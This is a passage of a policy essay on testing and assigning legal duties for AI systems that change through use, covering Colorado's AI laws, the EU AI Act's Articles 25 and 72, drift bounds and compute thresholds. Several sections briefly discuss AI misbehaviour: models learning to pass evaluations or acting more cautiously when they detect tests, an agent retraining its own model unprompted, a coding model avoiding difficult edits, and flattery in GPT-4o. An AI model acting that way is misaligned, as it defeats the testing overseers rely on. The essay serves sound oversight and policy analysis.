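A fixed schedule allows testing to happen even when nobody suspects a problem. If an assistant refuses slightly fewer harmful requests every week, a test on March 1 can measure the decline even if no user has complained. Outsiders can also check whether the developer tested on schedule.

The main drawback of testing by the calendar is the delay in finding faults. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day, it goes undetected for half the interval on average, which is six months for a yearly test. A product that hasn't changed also costs as much to test as one that has. A developer can prepare for a known date by making the system more cautious the week before and relaxing it afterwards. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the day at random or testing stored copies of earlier versions.

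The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required impact assessments at least once a year for AI systems that are a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Deployers would also have had to complete one within 90 days after an "intentional and substantial modification" became available. Each assessment would have covered the risk of discrimination, the data the system uses, and any measures of its performance. But deployers would only have had to include what they knew or could reasonably find out, so some might have repeated the developer's old figures without running a new test.

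The yearly assessment would have covered systems that drifted by themselves or learned as planned, which the 90-day rule missed. A modification counted under that rule only if it was deliberate and created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The law also exempted learning in use if the deployer had predetermined and documented the change, much as the EU's AI Act does.

Colorado's 90-day rule also let deployers use a changed system first and assess it later, whereas an EU conformity assessment comes before use. Assessing the system later avoids delaying urgent safety fixes, but a harmful update could affect job applicants for three months before anyone assessed it.

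None of this took effect. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the old law was due to start on June 30. The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). So Colorado never found out what yearly assessments would cost or how many problems they would reveal.

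### Monitoring without a timetable

EU law requires providers to monitor a high-risk system for as long as it is in use, but sets no dates for testing. The current text of the Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires them to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also write a monitoring plan and keep it in the technical file. The effort must be proportionate to the risk, so one provider might plan a weekly test and another a yearly review of data from its customers.

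*Article 72* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, with a list of what every plan must contain, by February 2, 2026. The omnibus of July 2026 replaced this requirement with guidance, including a template, due by September 2, 2027. That deadline is three months before the high-risk requirements begin to apply to providers of recruitment tools.

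It isn't clear what Article 72 requires before then. The omnibus text on EUR-Lex postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements, but not Article 72. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus*, the monitoring duty has applied to AI in certain regulated products since August 2, 2026. But the requirements these providers are supposed to monitor don't apply to their products until August 2028.

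### An expiry date on the test result

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that regulators need to understand that evaluations expire, and suggests reporting a "validity horizon" with each one. For example, a tester could mark each result with a date after which nobody should rely on it. If the law tied approval to that date, a developer that failed to re-test would lose its approval. If the law only required yearly re-testing, the developer would break a rule but might keep the product on sale.

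There is no accepted way to calculate the date. Suppose an assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests at release and the lowest acceptable rate is 98%. Earlier versions lost between 0.05 and 0.15 percentage points a month as they learned. At the faster rate, the assistant would reach the limit after

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 months,

so the tester might print a date six months away.

Projecting an expiry date from past results assumes that change is steady. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied suddenly became less safe at round 60, so a date projected from its first 50 rounds would have been far too late. One remedy is to add conditions, so that a result is valid until June 30 or until the system gets a new tool, whichever comes first. Developers will still want distant expiry dates because each renewal costs money, so somebody else should choose the date.

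### Counting the training

Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used fixed increases in training compute to decide when to re-test a model, but both have dropped those fixed amounts. A compute trigger is attractive because a developer already knows how much it has trained a model, so checking the trigger takes almost no effort.

The amount of training is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, 1,600 harmless examples were often enough to weaken a model's refusals. Fan and colleagues' model improved its own mathematics scores by editing its weights without any ordinary training. If a system changes only through memory, the number of training examples stays at zero. But a model could learn from a million spelling corrections and change very little in ways that matter for safety.

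The count is also easy to game. A developer could spread the training over several models with different names, or store lessons in memory instead of the weights. The count is better used to prompt a quick check than a full assessment.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The models that change most would therefore be tested most, but somebody has to define the distance.

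Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, give one definition. The provider lists the things that matter about a system, such as accuracy and security, and chooses a way to measure each. If *m*₁ to *mₙ* are the scores, a simple distance between the version at release (time 0) and the version at time *t* is

|*m*₁(*t*) − *m*₁(0)| + … + |*mₙ*(*t*) − *mₙ*(0)|.

They illustrate the problem with an imagined system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or keep monitoring them. After eight months, the hospitals' scanners get new firmware, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients.

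Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system would transfer rises from 30% to 36%. If the provider measures only accuracy, the distance is 0.5. If it measures both, the distance is 6.5, which would exceed a limit of 5. So this trigger catches only changes in what the provider measures. It would have missed the flattery in GPT-4o, because none of OpenAI's required tests measured it.

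A simple sum also counts a six-point improvement the same as a six-point loss. Ferrario and Hatherley let providers weight some measures more heavily and count losses more than gains. But a provider could then give little weight to whatever it expected to get worse, so it should have to commit to the formula before release.

Many companies already monitor drift, by which they usually mean a change in the incoming data. Their software compares recent inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. This can reveal that a frozen model no longer suits its surroundings, as might happen after the scanner upgrade. It doesn't show whether a learning model has started to behave differently when the inputs stay the same. Some researchers favour alarm limits that adapt to normal variation, but these are risky for a learning system because they could also adapt to a slow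 decline and fail to flag it.

### Small updates that add up

CERRE proposes exempting most routine updates from a new conformity assessment to avoid discouraging improvements. It also proposes periodic checks on whether these updates add up to a substantial modification.

Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists women at 98% of the rate for men when the vendor has it assessed, and the documented limit is 90%. Each monthly retraining lowers the figure by 0.7 points. Nobody would call any one of these changes substantial, but after a year the figure is

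98 − 12 × 0.7 = 89.6%.

A yearly comparison with the assessed version would catch this.

CERRE leaves open how often to check, who should do it and how much change is too much. It also says regulators should weigh the extra burden on companies. That burden seems modest if the provider has kept the assessed version and its test data, because the provider then only has to run one more comparison. The provider could game the check by releasing an unusually careful update just beforehand. Testing a randomly chosen version from the past year as well as the current one would make that harder.

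The worry that re-testing will discourage improvements is strongest for urgent safety fixes. If a company must finish a long assessment before it can close a security hole, the hole may stay open for weeks. A sensible rule would let the company release a narrow fix at once and test the result within, say, two weeks. The company would have to show that the fix was urgent and contained no new features, or it could call every update an urgent fix.

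### Looking inside the model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares testing behaviour to giving a driving test to a car that keeps modifying itself afterwards. It suggests also checking whether the brakes are still connected, which for a language model would mean finding the internal features, or patterns of activity, that produce refusals and measuring them after every update.

If researchers knew that 50 features were responsible for refusals, they could check those 50 instead of trying thousands of prompts. The check might take little enough compute to run on every update. It might also give early warning, because a safety mechanism could weaken inside the model before its answers changed noticeably. But the initiative calls this a research gap, because current methods describe a fixed model and researchers have no mature way to track features while a model learns.

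Cao and colleagues identified the copies with weakened refusals by probing the models' internal activity just before the answer began. A tester who applied the probe only at the end of the request would have concluded that nothing was wrong. So an internal measurement can reflect a loss of safety, but only if researchers know at what point to take it. The experiments didn't show that it detects the loss earlier than ordinary tests do.

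Internal measurements can also become training targets. If a developer trains a model to keep certain features stable and then uses those features as evidence of safety, a good result may show only that the training kept them stable. The developer would still need behavioural tests to confirm that the model refuses harmful requests.

### New tools, new users and incidents

Adding a tool is one of the easiest triggers for re-testing to apply, because someone usually has to connect the tool, and the test can focus on what it makes possible. CERRE lists other visible events that can change a system's risks, such as new data sources or the provider handing responsibility for monitoring to the deployer. A provider could avoid later tests by having many tools assessed at the start, which is fine if the testers tried them together.

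New uses are often harder to notice. CERRE gives the example of university teachers who use a general assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade students' work by hand against those answers. The assistant now has some influence over students' marks, but nobody has installed anything or announced a new purpose. Agents that write their own tools cause a similar problem, because no person decides to add the tool.

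Incidents can reveal faults that no tester thought of, and re-testing in response to them takes no work until one happens, but by then someone may have been hurt. People also can't report harm they don't know about. An applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly ranks low usually sees only the rejection.

Reporting rules can even give developers a reason to test less. Colorado's 2024 law would have required a developer to tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of finding through its own testing that a system had probably caused discrimination, or of receiving a credible report of this from a deployer. A developer that tested less would have found less to report, so an incident rule should be paired with a duty to look for problems.

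The five triggers would have responded quite differently to four changes described so far:

| Change | Fixed date | Amount of training | Distance from baseline | New tools or users | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's notes from ordinary coding weaken its refusals | At the next test | No, the weights stay the same | Yes, if the tests include harmful requests | No | Only after someone misuses it |
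| GPT-4o starts to flatter users | Probably too late | Perhaps | No, OpenAI had no required test for it | No | Yes, within days |
| A deployer connects an assistant to a mailbox | At the next test, if it includes the mailbox | No | Only if someone measures again with the mailbox | Yes, at once | Only after damage |
| The stroke system transfers more elderly patients | At the next test, if it compares age groups | Yes, if the retraining is large enough | Yes, if transfers by age are on the list | No | Only if someone traces a bad outcome to the update |

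### Constant testing and its side effects

The most demanding proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is continuous certification, in which regulators would see a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving the model once. Auditors would need ongoing access to the model's weights, the data it learns from and the way it updates.

Someone would also have to decide in advance what happens when a measurement crosses a limit. If this happens to the stroke system on a Saturday night, switching it off could be more dangerous than using a slightly worse version. The certificate would therefore need to specify a fallback, such as returning to the last approved weights.

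Constant testing also gives the system more chances to learn the test. The initiative warns that a model could learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. Testers can partly prevent this by testing a copy with its learning switched off and then deleting it, so that nothing from the test enters the weights or memory of the system in use. But the system could still learn from everyday use how customers normally write, and behave more cautiously when questions are formal and systematic. Realistic test prompts help, but the best source is real conversations, which users may not want to share.

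Testing each personal version separately multiplies the cost. The test described earlier for a one-point fall in refusals needs about 1,800 prompts, which would cost about $2.90 per copy at Li's price of $0.0016 per graded answer. For a million personal copies tested every month, grading alone would cost around $35 million a year. A 5% false-alarm rate would also wrongly flag 50,000 copies each month.

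Testing how the system learns would be cheaper. The initiative describes a coding assistant whose users sometimes object to refusals, and many of them are security professionals. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may learn that people who object usually have good reasons, and so refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Before release, a tester could put a few hundred copies through a simulated year of such conversations and measure how far their refusals fall. The developer could then run full tests only on a random sample of real copies and on those with the most worrying results from a short automatic check. Colorado's 2024 law would have allowed one assessment for a "comparable set" of systems, but copies that start out comparable may not stay that way for a year.

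Update logs also raise a privacy problem. Under the initiative, developers would record in detail what a model learned from use, so that investigators can work out why it changed. But a useful log of what a hospital's system learned might contain patients' details. The hospital could keep the log and send the developer only test scores, although the developer would then find it harder to diagnose a fault. Article 72 already makes a similar compromise by excluding the police's sensitive operational data from the provider's monitoring duty. That protects investigations but leaves providers with less evidence about some of the uses where mistakes matter most.

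The initiative also proposes that developers reduce the amount of testing by separating the fixed parts of a system, which contain its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. This is impossible in an ordinary language model, because the same weights encode both. Even in a system designed for separation, the overall behaviour can change while one part stays frozen. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had frozen weights and still carried out more harmful requests once they had stored memories. Separation is more useful if the fixed part can override the learning part, as when a separate filter can block any answer the learning part produces.

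### Telling users what changed

Even an update that passes every test can cause trouble if users don't know about it. Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users cannot say why a system now gives a different answer to the same question. The developer may have kept no useful record of the change, or the record may be in a technical file that a doctor has no time to read or cannot understand.

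This matters because people learn from experience when to trust a system. A doctor who has used the stroke system for eight months knows roughly which patients it will send elsewhere. After the update, some of that knowledge is wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a junior doctor who, four days after the update, decides to keep watching a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital that it trained its staff, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change.

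Ferrario and Hatherley propose a notice only when the system's distance from the released version exceeds a limit, which the provider sets well inside the approved range. Announcing every update wouldn't help much, because busy people soon ignore frequent notices. Doctors would see a short message in the stroke system, with the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. Auditors would get the full record, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the notice.

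Ferrario and Hatherley's rule always compares a system with the version at release, so once the system has changed by more than the limit, every later update triggers another notice, even if it changes almost nothing. Also comparing each update with the version in the last notice would fix this. New staff are another problem, because a doctor who started last month never knew the original version. Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested whether such notices improve decisions.

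Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), also relies on notices. It requires developers to tell deployers about "material updates" within a reasonable time. These include changes to a model's weights that the developer knows, or should know, are likely to materially affect the system's results in its intended use. Developers must keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. Someone who is refused a job or a loan can ask for the version number of the system the deployer used, if it has one.

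The duty to announce material updates could cover learning in use because, unlike the 2024 law's 90-day rule, it isn't limited to deliberate changes. But the law doesn't specify how to number a system that changes every night, or when many small changes together become a material update. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

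### One scheme for an essay-marking tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that marks essays out of 100 to 400 secondary schools. The AI Act would class it as high-risk, because it evaluates what pupils have learned. All schools share a frozen model, but each also has a small set of its own weights, which learn every night from teachers' corrections. A fixed rule outside the model sends every failing mark to a teacher. The company could combine the triggers like this:

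| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every week | The company marks 400 test essays with a temporary copy of each school's version and compares the marks with those from the assessed version |
| Average marks for a group of pupils move by more than 2 points | Teachers at that school get a short notice of what changed |
| They move by more than 4 points | The school returns to its last approved weights, and learning stops until the company has run a full test |
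| A school's copy has learned from 10,000 corrections | The company runs a full test of that copy |
| The company adds a subject, an age group or a tool | It runs a full test before schools can use the addition |
| A school credibly reports discrimination, or teachers overturn more than 5% of its marks in a month | The company and the school investigate using the update log |
| July 31 each year | Approval expires unless an outside body has compared 20 random copies, and the 20 that moved most, with the assessed version |

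The 400 test essays include 200 by pupils writing in a second language. Suppose the difference between the old and new marks for a single essay has a standard deviation of 8 points. The average difference for 200 essays then has a standard error of 8 / √200 ≈ 0.57 points, and chance would cause a false notice about once every three weeks across all the schools. With only 50 essays by second-language pupils, chance would cause about 31 false notices a week for that group.

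The temporary copies run with learning switched off, and the company deletes them afterwards. Each school keeps its own log, so the company receives test marks, and receives pupils' work only if there is an investigation. The company can release an urgent fix at once if it tests the fix within two weeks.

This would catch a lot, but it has weak points. All 400 copies could start giving marks 1.5 points higher without triggering a notice, so the company would also have to check the average across schools. The tests would miss a bias that leaves average marks unchanged, such as higher marks for essays that agree with a teacher's politics. The company runs the weekly tests itself, and an outsider sees the results only once a year. Complaints are uneven evidence too, since some pupils and parents are much more likely than others to challenge a mark.

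If a school returns to old weights in the middle of a term, pupils in the same class may also get different marks for equally good essays, depending on the week they handed them in. The school would then have to re-mark the earlier essays or let the unequal marks stand.

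## Who takes on the provider's duties when a deployer or user changes the system?

If one of the 400 schools turned off the limits on its essay-marking tool and let the tool learn freely from its teachers, the school might become the tool's provider under the EU's AI Act. It would then have all of a provider's legal duties, even though it has never developed any software. Article 25 of the Act sets out when this happens. Its rules work fairly well when an organisation knowingly changes a product, but they are much harder to apply when a product changes a little every day through use.

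### How someone else becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, covers distributors, importers, deployers and any "other third-party". One of these becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on sale or in use;
2. makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards;
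3. changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently after a change of name, but the article does not provide for this after a substantial modification or a change of purpose. In those cases, the customer can pay the vendor to do the work but remains legally responsible for it.

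The new provider must set up a quality management system, write the technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. It must then monitor the system throughout its use. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems.

The original provider stops being the provider of that system, though it keeps its duties for the copies it has sold to others. It must also help the new provider. Since July 2026, the article has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets. For example, it could run the customer's changed copy on a private set of test questions and report the scores without sharing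 the questions.

The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A customer who ignores this ban still becomes the provider, but has to manage without the help. On a literal reading, the ban doesn't protect a vendor whose product was high-risk from the start, because nobody can change such a product "into" a high-risk system. It mainly protects companies that sell general assistants.

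CERRE wants guidance on where such a ban must appear and whether the supplier must back it up with technical measures. A sentence deep in the terms of use may not be clear enough, particularly if the supplier's advertisements show the assistant ranking job applicants. Those advertisements could give the assistant a high-risk purpose, which would make the supplier the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

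### A bank fine-tunes a credit-scoring tool

Suppose a bank buys a tool that scores people's creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use, and fine-tunes it on its own loan records. The Act is fairly clear here because someone at the bank decided to make the change. If the vendor's original assessment allowed for customers' fine-tuning and the result stays within the documented limits, the bank remains a deployer. The vendor must list any pre-determined changes in the instructions for deployers, so the bank can check before it starts. If the vendor didn't plan for fine-tuning, the bank has to test the tool to find out whether the new training affects compliance. If it does, the bank becomes the provider.

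The rules are less clear about what happens afterwards. CERRE finds no direct duty on the bank to tell the vendor that it has modified the tool. The vendor may go on sending updates that it tested only on its own version. Article 25 doesn't cover what happens if one of these updates substantially changes the bank's copy. The vendor might then become the provider again, since it is now a third party modifying somebody else's system.

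### A company turns a general assistant into a recruiting tool

A company can become the provider of a recruiting tool without changing any weights. Adding a page for uploading CVs and a standing instruction to rank them is enough, because the new purpose makes the company the provider. The law is clear about this case too, but the company now has to show that the product is accurate and fair even though another company made its most important part.

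A company that takes on the provider's duties may need information held by a firm it has no contract with. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT models. A company that builds on Copilot has a contract with Microsoft, but Microsoft may not have full information about a model that OpenAI trained. If the company also fine-tunes a model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the model's developer or with the firm that supplied the training data.

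If the supplier of the assistant has banned high-risk uses, the company may have all of a provider's duties and no right to the help described above. But Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for it, setting out the information and assistance the provider needs. This duty has no exception for suppliers that have banned high-risk uses, and CERRE considers it unclear whether those suppliers must help.

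Schnurr warns that suppliers might refuse to serve high-risk fields such as medicine if these duties seem too vague or too heavy. The worry is reasonable, even though suppliers such as Microsoft, which was also involved in this CERRE project, would benefit from lighter duties. A supplier with a million customers may not think a few hospitals are worth the extra legal work.

The purpose can also change without anyone deciding that it should. A company may let its staff use an assistant to summarise CVs and conclude that this is only preparatory work, which the Act can exempt from the high-risk rules. A regulator can disagree, but the company makes the first judgement. Over the next few months, the staff start asking for comparisons, then for recommendations, and finally interview whoever the assistant ranks first. By then the use looks high-risk, but nobody can say exactly when the company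 became a provider.

### Recruiters' corrections retrain a shared tool

Suppose 40 companies share a high-risk recruitment tool. Their recruiters move candidates up or down its rankings, and every night the vendor's software retrains the shared weights on these corrections. After six months, the tool ranks people with career gaps so much lower that it exceeds the limits in the vendor's technical file. The exception for pre-determined changes no longer applies, so this is probably a substantial modification.

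Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it "makes" such a modification, which suggests a deliberate act. The recruiters only wanted a better shortlist, and many may not know that the tool learns from them. If the 40 companies supplied equal amounts of data, each contributed 2.5%. It would be strange to call them all providers of the same system, and arbitrary to pick one.

It makes more sense to treat the vendor as responsible for the change, because it chose to train on corrections, runs the training, and releases the new version each morning. It is already the provider, so it keeps its duties and has to carry out a new assessment. But if each company trained a separate copy on its own servers, a regulator could more easily conclude that the company had made the change, even though its recruiters had done the same work.

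The 40 companies still have a deployer's duties. They must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and tell the vendor if they see a risk. They must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. It isn't clear that this last duty covers corrections, because the Act defines input data as what a system uses to produce an output, and the vendor uses the corrections for training.

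In its July omnibus, the European Union acknowledged that deployers can cause bias themselves. It now allows them, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as people's ethnicity to detect and correct bias. A company could use such data to check whether its recruiters were teaching the tool to discriminate, but the omnibus doesn't require it to do so.

### A private user's habits shape a personal copy

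Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app that recommends insulin doses and counts as a high-risk medical device. She often dismisses its warnings about low blood sugar at night, so her copy learns to warn her later. She isn't a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. But Article 25 also applies to any "other third-party". Unlike the General Product Safety Regulation, it has no exception for consumers who change their own products.

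The better reading is that the company made the change, though the Act doesn't state this. The company designed the app to learn from dismissed warnings, and it could have limited how late a warning may come. A sensible regulator wouldn't treat a patient as the manufacturer of her own medical device just because she ignored some warnings.

Article 25 doesn't cover a general assistant that isn't high-risk. If the assistant learns from its owner's reactions to agree with everything she believes, nobody becomes a new provider or has to reassess her copy. The developer of the underlying model has duties for the model in general, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to test each personal copy.

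The position changes again if the assistant's owner runs a café and asks it to shortlist waiters. Because this is a professional use with a high-risk purpose, she could become the provider of a recruiting tool shaped by years of private conversations. Nobody else has an identical copy, so the supplier's test results may be a poor guide to how hers behaves.

### Changes that no person ordered

In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described controlled experiments in which an AI agent retrained the model it runs on without anyone telling it to. If this happened to a high-risk system, who would be the modifier?

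An AI agent that changes a system can't take on the provider's duties, because only people and organisations can be providers or deployers. The duties most naturally fall to the organisation that uses the agent, since it decides what the agent may do and which systems it can reach. A company couldn't escape its duties by explaining that a junior engineer had changed a product without permission, and an agent seems a similar case. But a company can ask an engineer what happened. If it keeps poor records of its agent's work, the agent's changes could make it a provider without its knowledge.

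The organisation that supplied the agent might also deserve some responsibility, especially if it knew of the risk and didn't warn customers. CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on how to divide duties between the two when an agent moves into high-risk work by itself. Until the Commission provides it, the advice from Nannini and colleagues is a reasonable start. They recommend that the agent's provider list every external action the agent can take, along with its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list would at least show whether the agent can reach a high-risk system.

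### When does a changed model get a new provider?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. When the bank fine-tunes its credit tool, it may become the provider of a new high-risk system and, separately, of a new general-purpose model. A model provider must write documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

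The Act doesn't specify what kind of modification creates a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their main test, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

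To make this easier to apply, the Commission added an indicative test based on computing power. A change is likely to be significant if the modifier's training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields. The full figures, 10²⁵ and 10²³, are roughly the smallest amounts of training computation that put a model in each group, so not knowing the real figure will rarely give the modifier a higher threshold.

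A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The original developer may still have duties for the model, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. A company that uses its modified model only internally may have no provider's duties. CERRE explains that this exemption applies only if the model isn't essential to a product or service for others, doesn't affect people's rights and doesn't pose systemic risk. A model that sorts a company's own invoices might qualify at first but lose the exemption once a service for customers depended on it.

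### Why small updates rarely count

The limit is very high compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trained a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computing power is six calculations per weight per token:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations.

A third of that is 9 × 10²³. A company that retrains all the weights would reach this limit after about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original data. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reported that the Commission's first draft set the limit at about 3 × 10²¹ calculations, whatever the size of the model. The final limit in this example is 300 times higher.

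| Change to the example model | Further training | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or stored memories | None | 0% |
| 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each | 0.8 million tokens | 0.000016% |
| A year of staff corrections, at a million tokens a day | 365 million tokens | 0.007% |
| One five-hour update with 2 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens | 0.04% |
| A year of such updates, added together | 3.5 trillion tokens | 70% |

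In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on that many harmless examples often weakened refusals. So a change can greatly affect safety while using almost none of the permitted computing power.

It also matters whether updates count separately or together. If each update counts separately, a company that retrains the model every five hours will never come near the limit. If the company has to add them together, it will pass the limit after about 17 months, with an update that may be no different from the one before.

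In principle the computing test is only a rule of thumb, so a small update that greatly increased a model's systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the test as firmer, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing power. A company reading this could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to look for smaller changes with large effects.

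The result also depends on who does the training. Orrick notes that further training by the original developer never creates a new model. A developer that updates one shared model from everyone's use therefore remains responsible for it, however much the model changes. If a customer trains a separate copy in the same way, the customer probably won't take on a model provider's duties, and the original developer may be unable to see the copy. As a result, a pharmaceutical company's copy could become dangerous without anyone having a clear duty under the model rules to test it.

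The Commission acknowledges that computing power is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and chose it partly because companies can estimate it easily. Yew and colleagues report that other researchers have criticised such thresholds as poor measures of risk that can be gamed. They add that if training happens across many devices, the total may be hard to measure, and a company could plausibly claim not to know it. Personal assistants that learn on people's phones would have this problem.

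Nannini and colleagues find a wider criticism in the legal literature, that the Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles. Comparing behaviour directly, as the proposed drift bounds do, would suit learning systems better. But it would take more work than adding up computing power, and nobody has agreed how large a difference in behaviour should make someone a provider.

### Staying below the line

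Yew and colleagues predict that some deployers will steer a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can deny having modified it substantially and avoid a provider's duties. They call this "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. Their examples are mostly predictions, because there was little documented avoidance of the AI Act when they wrote in 2025.

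The method would work well against the test for general-purpose models, because writing a prompt uses no training compute. It should work less well for high-risk systems, where the Act covers any change that affects compliance. If the bank told its credit tool to be cautious about applicants from certain districts, the effect could be just as unfair as fine-tuning the tool on biased loan records. A regulator should therefore compare the scores before and after the change and pay less attention to how the bank made it.

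But changing a system with a prompt isn't always an attempt to avoid the provider's duties. Prompts are inexpensive, and they are easier to inspect and undo than changes to weights. It would be a pity if strict rules on prompts removed the incentive to use them.

Vendors can avoid duties too. Yew and colleagues expect some to define a product's intended purpose very narrowly. The vendor then has fewer uses to test, and a customer who goes beyond them may become the provider. Yew and colleagues compare this with a dispute under EU data protection law, in which Microsoft argued that a school, not Microsoft, had to tell students how their data was used. A vendor could also describe a product for schools as a general-purpose tool that happens to be useful in education. Or it could ban high-risk uses in its terms and still sell to customers who obviously ignore the ban.

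Competition may limit how narrowly companies define a tool's purpose, since a hospital has little reason to buy a tool if using it normally would make the hospital the provider. But small customers are less likely to read the documents closely enough to notice. Yew and colleagues suggest requiring independent risk assessments, which would make it harder for companies to choose the cheapest classification for themselves.

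### Who should have the duties?

The main argument for leaving the duties with the developer is that it knows how it trained the system, where the system tends to fail and which version passed the original tests. The developer also decides whether the system learns from use, what it learns from and how much it may change. For example, Cursor's engineers could stop their coding model from avoiding difficult edits because they controlled its reward, while a customer could only have reported the problem.

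Having one company do the work is also cheaper. If each of the 40 companies in the recruitment example had to assess the same tool at €400,000, they would spend €16 million in total, and many of the assessments would repeat the same tests.

On the other hand, the customer chooses the purpose and often the data, sees the decisions, and can stop using the system immediately. The developer may see very little, and CERRE points out that a company with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor everything they do with its assistant. If the vendor stayed responsible whatever happened, a bank could train a tool on biased records and leave the vendor to deal with the consequences. Vendors would probably respond by locking their products, which would also prevent useful changes, such as adapting a medical tool to a hospital's own patients.

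Article 25 makes the choice harder because it transfers all the duties together from the old provider to the new one. The Commission's approach to general-purpose models is more flexible, because the developer can keep its duties while the modifier takes on duties only for its modification. A similar division would be fairer to a bank that had changed one part of a credit tool, but it would be hard to apply if the bank changed the weights. Training on one subject can alter behaviour on another, so someone would still have to test the whole system.

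The vendor should keep the provider's duties when the system changes through learning that the vendor designed and runs, even if customers supply all the data. The duties should move to a customer that changes the system's purpose, removes the vendor's limits or trains a copy that the vendor can't reach. That customer should also have to tell the vendor, so that both know who is responsible.

Contracts could settle some of this without a new law. Article 25 allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for agreements between providers and their suppliers. These could cover who keeps the tested version, who pays for new tests and how quickly each side must report a change. A bank's lawyers can negotiate such terms, but the café owner will probably accept whatever her assistant's supplier has written.

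## Who pays when a system that learned in use causes harm?

The AI Act sets out what companies must test and document, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. That right comes mostly from product liability law, which can make even a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The EU has rewritten its product liability rules with learning systems in mind. The American rules grew out of lawsuits over factory machines that employers had altered, and nobody knows yet how well those rules fit software that changes through use.

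### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. As first published, it applied to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the old rules applied to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on December 9 itself. The EU has since corrected the text to "after December 8, 2026", as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

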